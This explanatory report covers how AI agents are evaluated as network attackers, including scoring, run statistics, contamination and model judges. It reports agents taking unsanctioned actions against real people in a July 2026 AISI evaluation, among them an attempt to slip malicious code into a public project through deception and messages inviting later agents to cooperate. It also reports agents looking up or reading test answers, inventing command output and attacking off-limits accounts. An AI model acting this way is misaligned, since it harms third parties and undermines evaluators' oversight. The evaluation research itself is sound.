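The percentages are consistent with a total of 41 targets. For example, 13 of 41 is 31.7%. The score for Opus 4.7 excludes 12 attempts in which the model refused to continue for safety reasons.

A map of the network helped several agents very little. At the highest of three hint levels, which names the specific weaknesses, GPT-5.5's score rose to 46.3%, or 19 targets. Even when told where the weaknesses are, agents miss more than half of the targets, so finding weaknesses is only part of the difficulty.

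Liu and colleagues found that agents often failed to follow up on a success. In one range, the agents captured the server that hosts a company's internal wiki but did not search the wiki for passwords, one of which would have opened the company's code repository, which led to the next machine. PentestGPT-V2, a harness designed for penetration testing, failed on the same cases. Agents also wasted many steps on machines with no weakness, whereas an experienced tester would first consider which were worth attacking.

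The models' performance varied a good deal between attempts. GPT-5.5 failed to take over a server with a standard attack program in one attempt, but in another it wrote its own program and took over the same server.

### Why 31.7% and a complete run are compatible

The scores measure different things. GPT-5.5 finished one range in three of ten runs, while 31.7% is its average progress over eight ranges. The best agents captured almost everything in some of the eight and never got beyond the entry point in others. If all eight were the same size, an agent that captured every target in two ranges and a tenth of the targets in the other six would score 32.5%. From that score alone, the agent would seem far from completing any range, even though it had completed two.

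Average progress is the fairer comparison, and by that measure GPT-5.5 still did much better on The Last Ones, averaging about 22 of 32 steps (69%). The limits on each attempt explain some of the remaining gap. Liu and colleagues allowed 500 actions and two hours, and GPT-5.5 used an average of 85 minutes and apparently about 37 million tokens, only slightly more than the fewest tokens with which any model has completed The Last Ones. The average attempt ended before the two-hour limit, so some agents must have run out of actions or stopped by themselves, and more time alone might not have helped them.

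The networks also differ. Almost three quarters of the machines in AgentCyberRange are decoys, and some of its ranges include defences that The Last Ones lacks. Nobody has measured how much each of these differences affects the results. Running GPT-5.5 on the eight ranges with 100 million tokens per attempt would at least show the effect of the token budget.

Liu and colleagues also tested attacks on websites, a common way into a network that both GOAD and The Last Ones leave out. Without hints, GPT-5.5 found an average of 16.1% of the 110 weaknesses in 15 web applications, and this rose to 33.0% with the most detailed hints. It found fewer of the weaknesses that lay deep inside an application. An intruder does not need every weakness, and over three attempts GPT-5.5 found at least one in 12 of the 15 applications. Not every weakness lets an attacker into the network behind the website, so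 GPT-5.5 probably found a usable entry point in fewer than 12.

### Open and private ranges

Liu and colleagues have published AgentCyberRange's ranges and the software that runs them, so anyone can repeat the tests. Other researchers can change the budget, try another harness or check whether a target that no agent captured is solvable. Outsiders cannot do any of this with The Last Ones, and only people with access to the range could discover if one of its steps worked unreliably. CAISI's assessment involved a second government, but it was a joint project with AISI on the same range, so it is not an independent replication.

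Because the range is private, a model is unlikely to have read its solution. However, SpecterOps offers dozens of ready-made scenarios to AI companies as well as governments, so a developer's model could have practised on networks by the same designers without ever seeing The Last Ones. This would help much less than reading a walkthrough, but the designers may reuse attacks.

Model fees are modest for both kinds of range. Ten runs of The Last Ones at $85 each cost $850, and 12 runs of Zero Energy at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost come to about $2,000. Building Zero Energy took AISI five months, which must have cost far more. An open range spreads the cost of construction over everyone who uses it. SpecterOps hosts and maintains ranges for its customers, which saves them work but makes them depend on the company. AgentCyberRange's containers should be much easier to reset than GOAD's five Windows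 servers.

Containment also takes considerable time and staff. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, beyond the remit of their task. It had given the agents internet access to match the tools of a real attacker. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, introduced tighter internet controls and live monitoring, and reconsidered the design of its tests. It could not resume most of the work until about the beginning of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI had help from the National Cyber Security Centre, whereas a university group that downloads an open range has to arrange its own containment, usually with far fewer people.

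Evaluators could combine the two approaches by publishing private ranges once they are too easy to be useful. The Last Ones is a good candidate, since the best models now complete it in most runs. Publication would let others check the results from 2026 and study where older models failed. It would also end the series, because AISI could no longer assume that a new model had not seen the solution.

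## How success, progress and rule-breaking are scored

Most researchers who test AI agents as attackers report how often the agent succeeded, but few report how far it got when it failed. *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) reviewed 19 papers on 18 such systems, the latest from early 2025. Every paper gave success rates, but researchers tracked the smaller steps within a task for only six of the systems, and they defined steps differently. Newer tests on GOAD and the private ranges use several measures, and which model looks stronger can depend on the measure used.

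### Accounts and domains

Happe and Cito's studies of GOAD count compromised accounts. This measure works well early in an attack, when each account takes some effort to compromise, and it gives credit to an agent that never reaches a domain controller. It also doesn't require a complete list of GOAD's attack routes, which nobody has. Happe and Cito point out that without such a list, an evaluator cannot say what share of the weaknesses an agent found.

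The number of captured accounts becomes a misleading measure once an agent takes over a domain controller. GOAD has 30 user accounts in three domains, or ten per domain on average. Suppose an agent spends an hour capturing three accounts one at a time, and the third has administrative rights over the domain controller. The agent then copies the controller's database and gains the domain's other seven accounts in one step, raising its score from three to ten. Another agent that captures four accounts with four different techniques but never reaches the controller would score only four, although it may have shown a wider range of skills.

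Scores depend heavily on what counts as a compromised account. In the first study, Happe and Cito required the agent to obtain the password in readable form or to use the stolen hash or ticket. Under that rule, stealing a database of hashes without using them would add little to the score. The 2026 study of Cochise refers only to "fully compromised" accounts.

Accounts per hour, the measure in Happe and Cito's 2026 study, also depends on when the run stops. An agent that takes all 30 accounts in the first hour scores 30 if the run ends then and 15 if it lasts another hour. The two models in that study took accounts at very different rates but captured all three domains equally often.

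Counting compromised domains avoids the jump, because each domain counts once however many users it has. Exams for human testers are scored in a similar way, and Happe and Cito give the examples of taking four out of five domain controllers or becoming domain administrator, with time limits from eight hours to a week. But the measure is coarse, because an agent that fails at the last step before the controller scores zero, the same as one that never found a password. Counting domains can also give double credit for GOAD's parent and child domains, which share a forest. Reporting the number of compromised forests as well as domains would solve this.

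Counting compromised domains rewards agents for taking the shortest route. A company that pays for an assumed breach test usually wants to find as many weaknesses as possible, so an agent that takes over the domain in ten minutes by exploiting one mistake may be a dangerous attacker but a poor tester.

### Steps along a path

AISI's step count gives partial credit for unfinished runs. It suits The Last Ones because that range has an intended attack path, but it can undervalue a valid attack on a network with many routes.

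Scoring an agent by how many listed steps it completes can rank a failed attack above a successful one. Suppose a network's designers list ten steps, the last of which is taking the domain controller. One agent completes the first three, then finds an administrator's password in a place the designers overlooked and takes the domain controller. It scores four out of ten. A second agent follows the list, gets stuck after step seven and scores seven. The chain scores in dos Santos's study of NeuroSploit have the same weakness.

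Steps that specify commands are even more restrictive. Happe and Cito describe benchmarks in which the designers write "golden steps" in advance. If a golden step names an old program and the agent does the same thing with its improved successor, the agent may get no credit. They recommend defining each sub-task by its result, such as control of a particular account. They also recommend recording what an agent needs before it can attempt the sub-task and what becomes possible afterwards.

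An evaluator could replace the list with a map of the network's routes and score an agent by how many steps remain on the shortest route to the goal. The agent with the unexpected password would then get full credit. On GOAD, however, any such map would be incomplete.

Tracking an agent's progress can affect that progress. Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, has an optional mode in which the evaluator asks the agent a question about each sub-task in turn, such as which files contain the account credentials. From this question, the agent learns that such files exist and matter. Scores from this mode help evaluators find which skill a model lacks, but they are a poor guide to how the model would do without the questions.

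### Complete runs, cost and human time

Full completion is the easiest measure to interpret, but it does not count partial progress. Claude Opus 4.6 got halfway through The Last Ones on average, yet by this measure it did no better than a model that could not get past the first machine.

A low cost per run may only mean that the agent gave up early. Cost per success corrects for this, while cost per account fluctuates because the account count changes in jumps. Happe and Cito recommend estimating costs in dollars because models divide text into tokens differently. Prices change often, so evaluators should publish token counts too.

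Human-equivalent time is the time a skilled person would need for a task. It allows rough comparisons between tasks that have nothing else in common, such as a 32-step range and a single exploit. It can mislead because it describes the task and not the model. AISI estimates that an expert would need 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, but a model that completes the range in three of ten runs cannot reliably do 20 hours of expert work.

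The time estimate also depends on the expert, since someone who has attacked similar networks will be much faster. Some of the hours may be spent waiting for software to guess a password. Steps also differ in length. If the early ones take minutes and the late ones take hours, an agent that completes the first half of the steps has done far less than half the work.

### What ten runs can show

AISI's published results on The Last Ones mostly come from ten runs per model, which leaves a wide range of possible success rates. A 95% Wilson interval contains every true rate p for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of p. With n runs, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For three successes in ten runs, the lowest such rate is about 11%. The standard error there is 9.9 percentage points, and 1.96 times that is about 19 points, the distance from 11% to the observed 30%.

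| Complete runs | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0–28% |
| 1 of 10 | 10% | 2–40% |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 11–60% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 31–83% |
| 12 of 12 | 100% | 76–100% |

The interval given earlier for three of ten, 7% to 65%, is wider because it comes from an exact method, which is more conservative with small samples.

A model that fails all ten runs may still succeed in a quarter of future runs. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes on Zero Energy are strong evidence of a high success rate, but they don't rule out a failure rate of one in five.

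One checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten runs, and the other in six of ten. If the checkpoints were equally good, nine successes in 20 runs would split at least this unevenly about 37% of the time by chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.37). The difference is therefore not statistically significant at the conventional 5% level.

The ten runs show that both checkpoints can complete the range, but the test does not show that their success rates are equal. An approximate 95% interval for the difference runs from −12 to +60 percentage points, so the newer checkpoint could be slightly worse, the same or much better.

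A model would need at least nine successes in ten attempts to differ significantly from a model with three. Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, significantly less often than a leading US model, which succeeded seven times (p ≈ 0.02). The difference between Kimi K3 and the other US model, which succeeded six times, is not quite significant (p ≈ 0.06).

Academic studies use even fewer runs. Of the 18 evaluations that Happe and Cito reviewed, 14 state the number of runs per model, which ranges from one to ten with a median of five. (The review's text gives the maximum as six, but its table lists one evaluation with ten.) Happe and Cito recommend at least five runs, based on the averages in these papers and not on how many runs a comparison needs. With five runs each, two models must differ by at least four successes for the difference to be statistically significant.

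For their GOAD study, Happe and Cito instead kept running each model configuration until two runs in a row produced no new account or lead. The most any configuration needed was six runs, so they ran every configuration six times. This is a sensible way to find out what kinds of attack an agent tries, but it does not give a precise success rate.

AISI has released a tool called optstop that continues testing where uncertainty is high and stops where an estimate is precise or stable enough. On a slow range this could save a lot of time, because a model that fails nearly every run needs fewer runs for the same precision than one that succeeds half the time. The evaluator has to fix the stopping rule in advance, because stopping when the result looks impressive will overstate the success rate.

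Publishing the final step of every run would help too, because an average number of steps does not show how much the runs varied.

### At least one success in k attempts

If an agent succeeds with probability p on each attempt and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| Chance per attempt | At least one in 3 | At least one in 10 |
|---|---|---|
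| 5% | 14% | 40% |
| 10% | 27% | 65% |
| 30% | 66% | 97% |
| 60% | 94% | over 99% |

A score that counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds suits an attacker who can keep trying, but it makes an unreliable agent look reliable. A model that succeeds 30% of the time has a 66% chance of at least one success in three attempts but less than a 3% chance of succeeding in all three. Scores with different values of k are also hard to compare. A model with a 10% success rate gets about the same score with ten attempts as a model with a 30% success rate gets with three.

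The result of a single attempt depends too much on luck. Liu and colleagues also report a single-attempt score for movement inside a network, on which Claude Opus 4.7 captured 12.2% of the targets, behind Qwen-3.7-Max (19.5%) and GLM-5.1 (17.1%). Over three attempts, Opus 4.7 averaged 15.0%, higher than both of the other models.

The formula's assumptions don't hold in these same results, so it predicts too much success. GPT-5.5 captured an average of 31.7% of the targets per attempt. If it had that chance with every target each time, it would have captured about 68% of them at least once in three attempts, but it captured 43.9%. In the tests on websites, the formula predicts 41%, but GPT-5.5 found 28.2% of the weaknesses. This is probably because some targets are easy for the model and others are almost impossible, and extra attempts help little with the hardest ones.

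Forecasts about real companies need to account for how success rates differ between networks. Suppose a model succeeds 60% of the time on half of all networks and never on the other half, so its average success rate is 30%. Three attempts on one randomly chosen network have a 47% chance of at least one success. An attacker who instead tried three randomly chosen companies once each would have a 66% chance.

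Attempts can also influence each other directly if the evaluator does not reset the network between them, or if agents with internet access leave something online that later agents can use.

### Checking that a success happened

A flag is the simplest form of proof, but it doesn't show how the agent obtained the string. The agent may have carried out the intended attack, found a forgotten copy or looked up the answer online.

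Checking the machine's state comes closer to measuring what the evaluator wants to know. In AgentCyberRange, the agent has to leave a marker on each machine it captures, and when a task requires full control, the marker must be somewhere ordinary users cannot write. For websites, the software tests the agent's proof, for example by checking that it can read a random string from the database. The software then compares the location of the weakness with a reference list, so an agent gets no credit for a different weakness of the same type. This prevents false credit but also ignores real discoveries that are not on the list.

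Liu and colleagues also record why each run ended, which lets them separate a model's failures from equipment failures. Refusals are harder to classify. Liu and colleagues excluded the attempts in which Opus 4.7 declined to continue, which is reasonable if the aim is to measure what the model can do. But an evaluator who wants to know what a customer can get from the product should count a refusal as a failed attack.

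Expert reading of logs provides the most detail. According to Happe and Cito, the professional testers who read the GOAD logs could also replay an attack or try the captured credentials on the network. They compared the reported accounts and weaknesses with GOAD's configuration file. Using outside testers was unusual. In every paper in Happe and Cito's review, researchers examined the error logs, usually their own.

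Agents sometimes claim successes they have not had. Dos Santos's unaided models, for example, invented program output. An agent may also misread a real result. A Windows server that allows guest access may accept any name and password as a guest login, which the agent can mistake for a captured account. Happe and Cito warned their models about this.

The best protection against false claims of success is for the evaluator to check the result independently of the agent's summary, by logging in with the password the agent reports or looking for the marker on the machine. If that is impossible, the evaluator can check the recorded output of each command, provided the agent cannot alter the record. Cochise keeps its logs on the computer that runs the harness, so Happe and Cito can rule out tampering by the agent.

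### A model as judge

Reading logs is slow and expensive, but flags and markers cannot show whether an agent worked carefully. *PentestJudge* describes how researchers at Dreadnode tried using a language model to review the logs instead. They had an agent based on GPT-4.1 try to become administrator of GOAD's "north" domain, then selected three of its runs for grading, which averaged 138 tool calls each.

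Human experts helped write a rubric in the form of a tree. It divides the quality of a test into objectives, operational security (such as stealth and care with the systems) and thoroughness. It then divides each of these further until every branch ends in a yes-or-no requirement, such as that the agent never contacts a particular machine. The judge receives one requirement at a time, along with tools for searching the record of the run, which is too long for some models to read at once. The score of each branch is the weighted average of the scores below it.

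Thirteen models graded each run five times, and the researchers compared their answers with those of human experts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, agreeing with the experts on 85% of the requirements and reaching an F1 score of 0.83, compared with 0.49 for a judge that answered at random. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a judge accepts requirements the agent did not meet or rejects requirements it met. All the judges date from 2025 or earlier, so current models would probably do better.

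The average hides large differences between types of requirement. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.86 on objectives but only 0.50 on operational security, where GPT-4.1 scored 0.88. The researchers suggest using different models for different parts of the rubric.

Some judges missed scope violations. The rubric put one account off limits because it belonged to the software that had installed the lab, but the agent attacked it in some runs. Weaker judges looked at a handful of the agent's actions, saw no mention of the account and passed the agent. Stronger judges searched the whole record for the account's name, and even a plain text search would have done better than the weaker judges here. A judge has to check the whole record to confirm that an agent never broke a rule, although one example is enough to prove a violation.

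Other errors came from ambiguous wording in the rubric. It prohibited brute-force guessing of logins, and some judges applied the ban to guessing a password offline from a stolen hash, which does not touch the company's login system. More precise wording corrected such mistakes.

The study covers three runs by one agent on one network. The judges gave similar answers each time they graded a run, but a judge can make the same mistake five times, so the researchers expect little benefit from majority votes. They also report that similarly skilled human graders agreed about the same run. That agreement is surprising, and experts who had not helped write the rubric might have interpreted the rubric differently.

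Price is the strongest argument for model judges. The best judge cost $8.95 per run. Claude 3.5 Haiku, with an F1 score of 0.74, cost $0.82, which the researchers estimated was 115 times less than a human expert at $120 an hour. An accuracy of 85% means 15 wrong answers per hundred requirements. That error rate may be acceptable for comparing how thoroughly two agents work, but it is too high for deciding whether an agent took over a domain, which the evaluator can check on the domain controller, or for clearing an agent of a serious rule violation.

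### The July 2026 evaluation

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July 2026 evaluation that compared a new cyber range with an existing one. AISI tested seven models in 122 runs, with internet access and without the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. These actions were the most important thing those agents did, but a success rate would not have shown them.

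In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used deception to get it approved, but a human maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it says harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the agents used the internet access AISI had given them and did not break out of its isolated systems.

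Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The actions occurred in 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) and 1 of 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs (3%). A Fisher test gives p ≈ 0.02, which would normally suggest a real difference between the models.

But the test assumes independent runs, and these were not, because one agent left public messages offering to cooperate, along with accounts and other material that later agents found and used. OpenAI (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol also used something that another company's agent had left online. A single agent took most of the 19 actions in one sustained effort, so the count does not represent 19 separate decisions to break the rules.

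It is also unclear how plainly the rules forbade the behaviour. The task named the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but it did not say what the agents could do on the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the task description led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the intended scope. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to behave this way, but some agents left the range even when they had the instructions they needed to solve it as intended. AISI cannot yet say to what extent the agents believed they were in a fictional test.

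The rate of 10 in 122 therefore applies to these models, with these instructions and without their usual filters, so it is not an estimate of how often the public versions would do the same. But it shows that the behaviour can occur without anyone asking for it.

Live internet access makes a cyber range more realistic in one way, but it also lets an agent look up published solutions and reach systems and people that the evaluator does not control. AISI can reset its own range, but it needed help from GitHub, a platform for sharing software, to remove what the agents had left there. A completed run might then reflect skill on the range, outside help or pressure on someone outside the test, so evaluators should report results with and without internet access separately.

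### Success outside the permitted network

There is a good case for counting a run as a success if the agent reaches its goal by attacking a supplier outside the permitted network. A criminal would also ignore that boundary, and an agent that can get in this way is dangerous whatever the exercise's rules. If the evaluator records a failure, the model gets a lower score for a run that showed a dangerous capability.

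The agent went outside the range, so it did not complete the task the other models attempted, which was to find a way through it. Paid testers may also attack only the client's systems, because the client can't give permission for anyone else's. A tester who gains control of the domain by breaking into another company has not done the job and may have committed a crime.

A single score cannot satisfy both arguments. If a rubric like the one in *PentestJudge* gave objectives 80% of the weight and respect for scope 20%, an agent that met every objective but attacked a third party would score 80%. That is the same score as an agent that stayed within the rules and met three quarters of the objectives. Separate scores for capability and compliance would show the difference, as in this invented example with 100 runs per model.

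| Outcome | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal inside the permitted network | 40 | 40 |
| Reached the goal by leaving it | 20 | 0 |
| Left it without reaching the goal | 10 | 0 |
| Stayed inside and failed | 30 | 60 |

The two models are equally good at the task as set. Model A is more dangerous in the hands of someone who doesn't care about the rules, because it succeeded 60 times when all routes are counted. It also broke the rules in 30 runs, so a company choosing a testing tool would prefer model B. A government estimating the threat from criminals would look at model A's 60 successes.

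A weak model may stay within the rules only because it lacks the skill to break them, so compliance scores are best compared between models of similar ability. If the harness blocks forbidden commands, the evaluator has to count the blocked attempts, or the model will appear more compliant than it is. Evaluators can simulate outside systems to study rule-breaking without exposing real people to it. In one such test, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

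Evaluators also have to separate an agent's choices from their own mistakes. OpenAI describes a test by Irregular in which the models were told they had no internet access. A configuration error had connected them, and the fictional target's name happened to match a real website. One model left the permitted environment and broke into the real site, apparently thinking that it was following its instructions and that the site was part of the exercise.

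A useful compliance record would distinguish between actions the instructions forbade, actions they left unclear, and actions caused by an error in the test. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions in July arguably belong in the unclear group, because nobody had told the model what it was allowed to do on the internet. AISI classed them as unsanctioned because they involved real accounts and services outside the range and the task did not require them.

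## Public solutions, recognisable details and saturation

An agent can follow every rule of a test and still get a misleading score if it has access to the answers. GOAD's walkthroughs and configuration files are public, so a model may have seen them in training, and an agent with internet access can look them up during a run. Both kinds of exposure to a test's solutions are called contamination. GOAD's *Game of Thrones* names may also help an agent guess passwords, even if it has never read about the lab. The network may also have become so easy that good agents all score about the same.

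These problems need different remedies, though people often conflate them. A model without internet access can still use what it learned in training, and renaming a network's users does not make the network harder to attack.

### Solutions in the training data

Happe and Cito checked the logs of their first GOAD study for contamination by looking for information the agent used but had not found during the run. When an agent works without prior knowledge of the lab, every password it uses has a source earlier in the log, such as a file it opened or a hash it cracked. They expected a model that had learned GOAD's solutions to take shortcuts, such as logging in with one of the lab's well-known passwords and skipping the search for a first account. They found no such case.

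Some of the agent's failures support this conclusion. It kept trying to crack a service account's password that was too strong for its word list, which it would not have needed to do if it had remembered the password. It also opened a message between two characters and recognised their names, but did not match them to user accounts or try the hint in the message as a password. The agent therefore probably did not remember the lab in detail, although a model can memorise only part of a text.

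The evidence about newer models is weaker. In his tests without a harness, dos Santos told three versions of Claude Opus that the target was GOAD. None of them tried to attack the certificate server or the trust between forests, although GOAD's public descriptions mention both. They therefore made little use of any solutions they had memorised.

The log check works best for passwords that nobody could guess. A successful login with a weak password is ambiguous because Happe and Cito allowed password spraying, which means trying a few likely passwords on many accounts. If an agent includes a remembered password in its list, the login looks like a lucky guess.

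The check also misses memories that affect only the agent's choices. Suppose a model remembers that one of GOAD's accounts has its password in a description field. It lists the accounts, reads the field and logs in. Every step has a source in the log, but without the memory, it might have overlooked the field or spent an hour on something else. The sample is also small, and zero cases in six runs is compatible with shortcuts in up to 39% of runs, by the Wilson method.

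Later models need their own check. The study used the December 2024 version of o1 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The training data of newer models may include more walkthroughs, as well as the study itself and the full logs of successful attacks that Happe and Cito published. A newer model may also recall the same text more accurately. In their 2026 paper, Happe and Cito do not report repeating the check on the newer models they tested.

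Solutions can also enter a test through the harness. The seven attack chains that dos Santos wrote for NeuroSploit include one through linked databases and one across a forest trust, and GOAD contains both routes. Both also occur in real networks, so the overlap does not prove that he wrote the chains for GOAD. But if a developer writes instructions with a particular lab in mind, the model doesn't need to remember the solution. The log check would not detect this, because every step follows from the instructions.

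### Solutions found during a run

An agent can find a solution online even if the test is newer than the model. The best counts come from Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks taken from past competitions. Participants have published solutions to many of the tasks.

*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, describes how CAISI, the US government centre that helped assess Kimi K3, searched its old evaluation logs for cheating with a tool based on a language model. People then reviewed each successful case. On Cybench, CAISI found three cases where GPT-5 used an online solution to solve a task, and one where o3 did. In one case, GPT-5 downloaded published solutions, searched them for text in the flag format and submitted the result. CAISI found no such cases for the other models, which included four versions of Claude and several models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

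Hamin and Edelman report that agents succeeded this way in 0.3% of the Cybench logs. This is a lower bound, because the tool may have missed cases. The effect on one model's score can be larger than this average and depends on the number of attempts per task, which varied between models. If GPT-5 had one attempt at each of the 40 tasks, its three cases would have added 7.5 percentage points to its score. With ten attempts per task, they would have added less than one point.

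Four cases are too few to establish a trend. Still, CAISI notes that GPT-5 and o3 were among the more recent and capable agents, and agents that search better will probably find more solutions. Both models are now old, so the rate for current models could be much higher.

The 0.3% figure cannot be applied to GOAD. Finding a flag online completes a Cybench task, but an agent that finds a GOAD walkthrough still has to carry out the attacks, some of which may fail on that particular installation. However, a GOAD walkthrough covers the whole network, so a single search could influence everything the agent does afterwards, whereas a Cybench solution helps with only one task.

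The agent in Happe and Cito's first study could have made such a search. It installed missing programs from the internet, sometimes by copying a public code repository. GOAD's repository, which includes the configuration of its accounts, is on the same kind of site. CAISI observed a similar leak on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents repair real software bugs. It had allowed internet access so that agents could install the software they needed. In two cases, o3 used the connection to read a newer version of the code that already contained the fix.

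Real attackers use the internet, so banning internet access completely makes the test less realistic. It would be fairer to let the agent read about techniques but not about the test network, since companies don't publish walkthroughs of their own weaknesses. This rule is hard to enforce on GOAD because its walkthroughs are also teaching material, and a search for a technique may return one.

Hamin and Edelman recommend stating clear rules in the task and reviewing the logs for violations. CAISI's follow-up post, *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, argues for AI tools that help evaluators find such problems as agents work on longer tasks.

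Cutting the agent's internet connection is more reliable because it does not depend on whether the agent obeys instructions. Cochise allows this because, as Happe and Cito note, only the computer that runs the harness needs internet access. Before the run, the evaluator then has to install every program the agent might need.

An isolated test can still contain its own answers. CAISI found that agents had read a Cybench flag from a configuration file mistakenly left accessible to them. Secrets left behind by the installer could also expose answers on a Windows network, and GOAD's maintainer warns about such secrets in a related lab.

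### Clues in the names

In Happe and Cito's first study, the planner linked the user names to *Game of Thrones* and proposed matching passwords. For one character, it suggested a famous line from the series and her titles combined with the year 2022. The year did not come from the theme, because the instructions had told the model that the company set up its directory in 2022.

A model that knows the series could make such guesses without any memory of GOAD, even on a network it has never read about. Happe and Cito consider this ability particularly valuable, and the professional testers they spoke to agreed. Employees often build passwords from the names and birth dates of relatives, a nearby lake, or the company's name and postal code. An attacker who notices the pattern has a better chance of guessing them than one who works through a standard list.

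Passwords are easier to guess on a test network based on a television series than they would be in most companies. Each character has a small set of widely known titles, mottos and possessions, all of which appear in a model's training data. A real employee's user name doesn't reveal the personal details she might use in a password, such as her children's names or her favourite lake. Suppose the network locks an account after five failed logins, so the attacker risks only four guesses. If the series suggests 20 equally likely passwords and one of them is correct, the chance of success is 20%. With 2,000 candidates for a real employee, it is 0.2%.

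The theme matters less when the agent guesses offline from a stolen hash, because it can try a long list of passwords without locking the account.

Guessing a secret from context fails if the secret is hard enough. On Cybench, every model that CAISI examined for this behaviour tried to guess at least one flag from words in the task, and none succeeded. GOAD is more vulnerable to guessing because its designers deliberately gave some accounts passwords that people might choose.

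Whether a themed guess distorts the result depends on the purpose of the test. Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator implemented it. A network test should measure the use of context, so the guess is legitimate. The gap is in how much easier the theme makes the guess. Happe and Cito do not report how many accounts the themed guesses opened, so how much the theme affected their results is unknown.

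The names may also reveal that the network is a practice lab, in which case the agent can infer that a usable route exists.

### A test that has become too easy

A test is saturated when the best systems complete it so often that it no longer distinguishes between them. Happe and Cito (2026) found that both models in their study took over all three domains in three of five runs, and concluded that targets of this difficulty leave "little headroom for measuring further progress."

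A success rate of 60% leaves room to measure improvement. With about 32 runs per model, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 60% and 90%. But comparisons require many more runs as success rates approach 100%. For the same chance of telling 95% from 99%, each model would need about 285 runs, which would take 24 days on one copy of GOAD at two hours per run. GOAD is not fully saturated, but it is probably of little further use for ranking the strongest models.

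Patching the servers does not seem to restore much of the difficulty. Sunkavally (2025) explains in *NodeZero® vs. GOAD* that NodeZero's 14-minute takeover was on a patched network, a detail left unclear in Horizon3's announcement. This is the vendor's own account of its product, but it suggests that GOAD's misconfigurations alone are enough for a fast takeover.

GOAD remains useful for questions other than which model is the strongest attacker. For example, it can be used to compare costs. The two models in Happe and Cito's 2026 study took over the whole network equally often but at very different prices. GOAD may also suit small models, which have more room to improve on it. Organisations that do not want to send confidential data to an outside provider need such models because they can run them themselves.

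Researchers can also use GOAD to compare harnesses, even if every run ends in a takeover. Cochise labels every call to the model with its purpose, so they can measure what share of the budget goes to revising the plan or recovering from failed commands. *PentestJudge* used GOAD to grade how carefully an agent works. These grades are also useful when every run succeeds, because an agent can capture every domain while breaking the rules.

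Public solutions and recognisable details still matter once a range is saturated, because contamination can distort these comparisons too. If a small model has memorised a walkthrough and a larger one has not, the small model will look more efficient than it is.

### What the remedies can fix

Keeping a range private, as AISI does with The Last Ones, keeps its solutions out of public view. But if the model runs on its developer's computers, the harness sends the developer a record of the range with every run, so the evaluator needs an agreement that the developer will not keep these records or train on them. A private range can still saturate, because it becomes too easy as models improve.

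Renamed copies take less work to make. Dreadnode's *DreadGOAD*, a heavily modified public version of GOAD, includes a program that makes "graph-isomorphic" copies of a lab. The accounts, machines and permissions have different names but connect in the same way as in the original, so all the attack paths remain. A copy with ordinary names lacks the television theme, and user names remembered from the original do not work on it. An agent that searches online for the new names will not find a walkthrough.

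An agent could still remember the route through GOAD, and a disguised copy is no harder than the original. Once researchers publish a copy or its logs, later models may learn from those too. Generating new copies for every study is therefore better than replacing GOAD with one standard disguised version.

Evaluators can also plant false solutions, for example by changing an account's password and recording every attempt to log in with the old, published one. This works best if the old password is hard to guess. An agent that tries it without having found it in the test network must have remembered it or looked it up, and an agent without internet access must have remembered it. This method detects contamination but does not prevent it. It can also miss contamination, because an agent that never tries the old password may have remembered something else.

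Publishing a false walkthrough online would catch some agents that search for solutions, but it would also mislead people who use GOAD to learn, and it might end up in the training data of later models. Planting a false solution inside the test network instead avoids both problems.

Of these remedies, only a fresh network with a different layout also makes a remembered route useless. Such a network is expensive to build and check, and its scores are hard to compare with old ones because its difficulty is unknown. It helps against saturation only if it is also harder. Happe and Cito suggest hardened networks with fewer weaknesses, networks that an attacker has to cross in several stages, and active defenders.

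For GOAD, the most practical combination is an offline attacker's machine, new copies for each study and a few planted passwords. None of these makes the test harder, so evaluators also need new, harder networks to rank the strongest agents.

### The same agent on a disguised copy

The most direct way to measure how much recognition helps is to run the same agent on public GOAD and on a disguised copy with the same structure. Both runs have to use the same harness, token budget, starting information and Windows versions, and the attacker's machine should have no internet access in either. Unlike the instructions dos Santos used, the agent's instructions must not name the lab. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison, although Dreadnode now offers the main tool for it.

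New passwords should be as easy or hard to crack as the ones they replace, so that the change does not block an attack route. Using several disguised copies reduces the risk that one of them is accidentally easier or harder. Researchers could also run a scripted attack, with no language model, on every copy. The script should read all names from the network and contain no passwords from GOAD. If it succeeds equally often on every copy, the copies are probably about equally difficult.

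A second type of copy would separate memory from theme. Its users would have names and matching passwords from a different well-known series. The results might look like this invented example:

| Network | Complete takeovers | Possible advantages for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Original GOAD | 70% | Remembered details, theme, remembered route |
| Copy based on another series | 60% | Theme, remembered route |
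| Copy with ordinary names and passwords | 45% | Remembered route |

Here, remembered details would account for about 10 percentage points and the theme for about 15, assuming the model has learned both series equally well.

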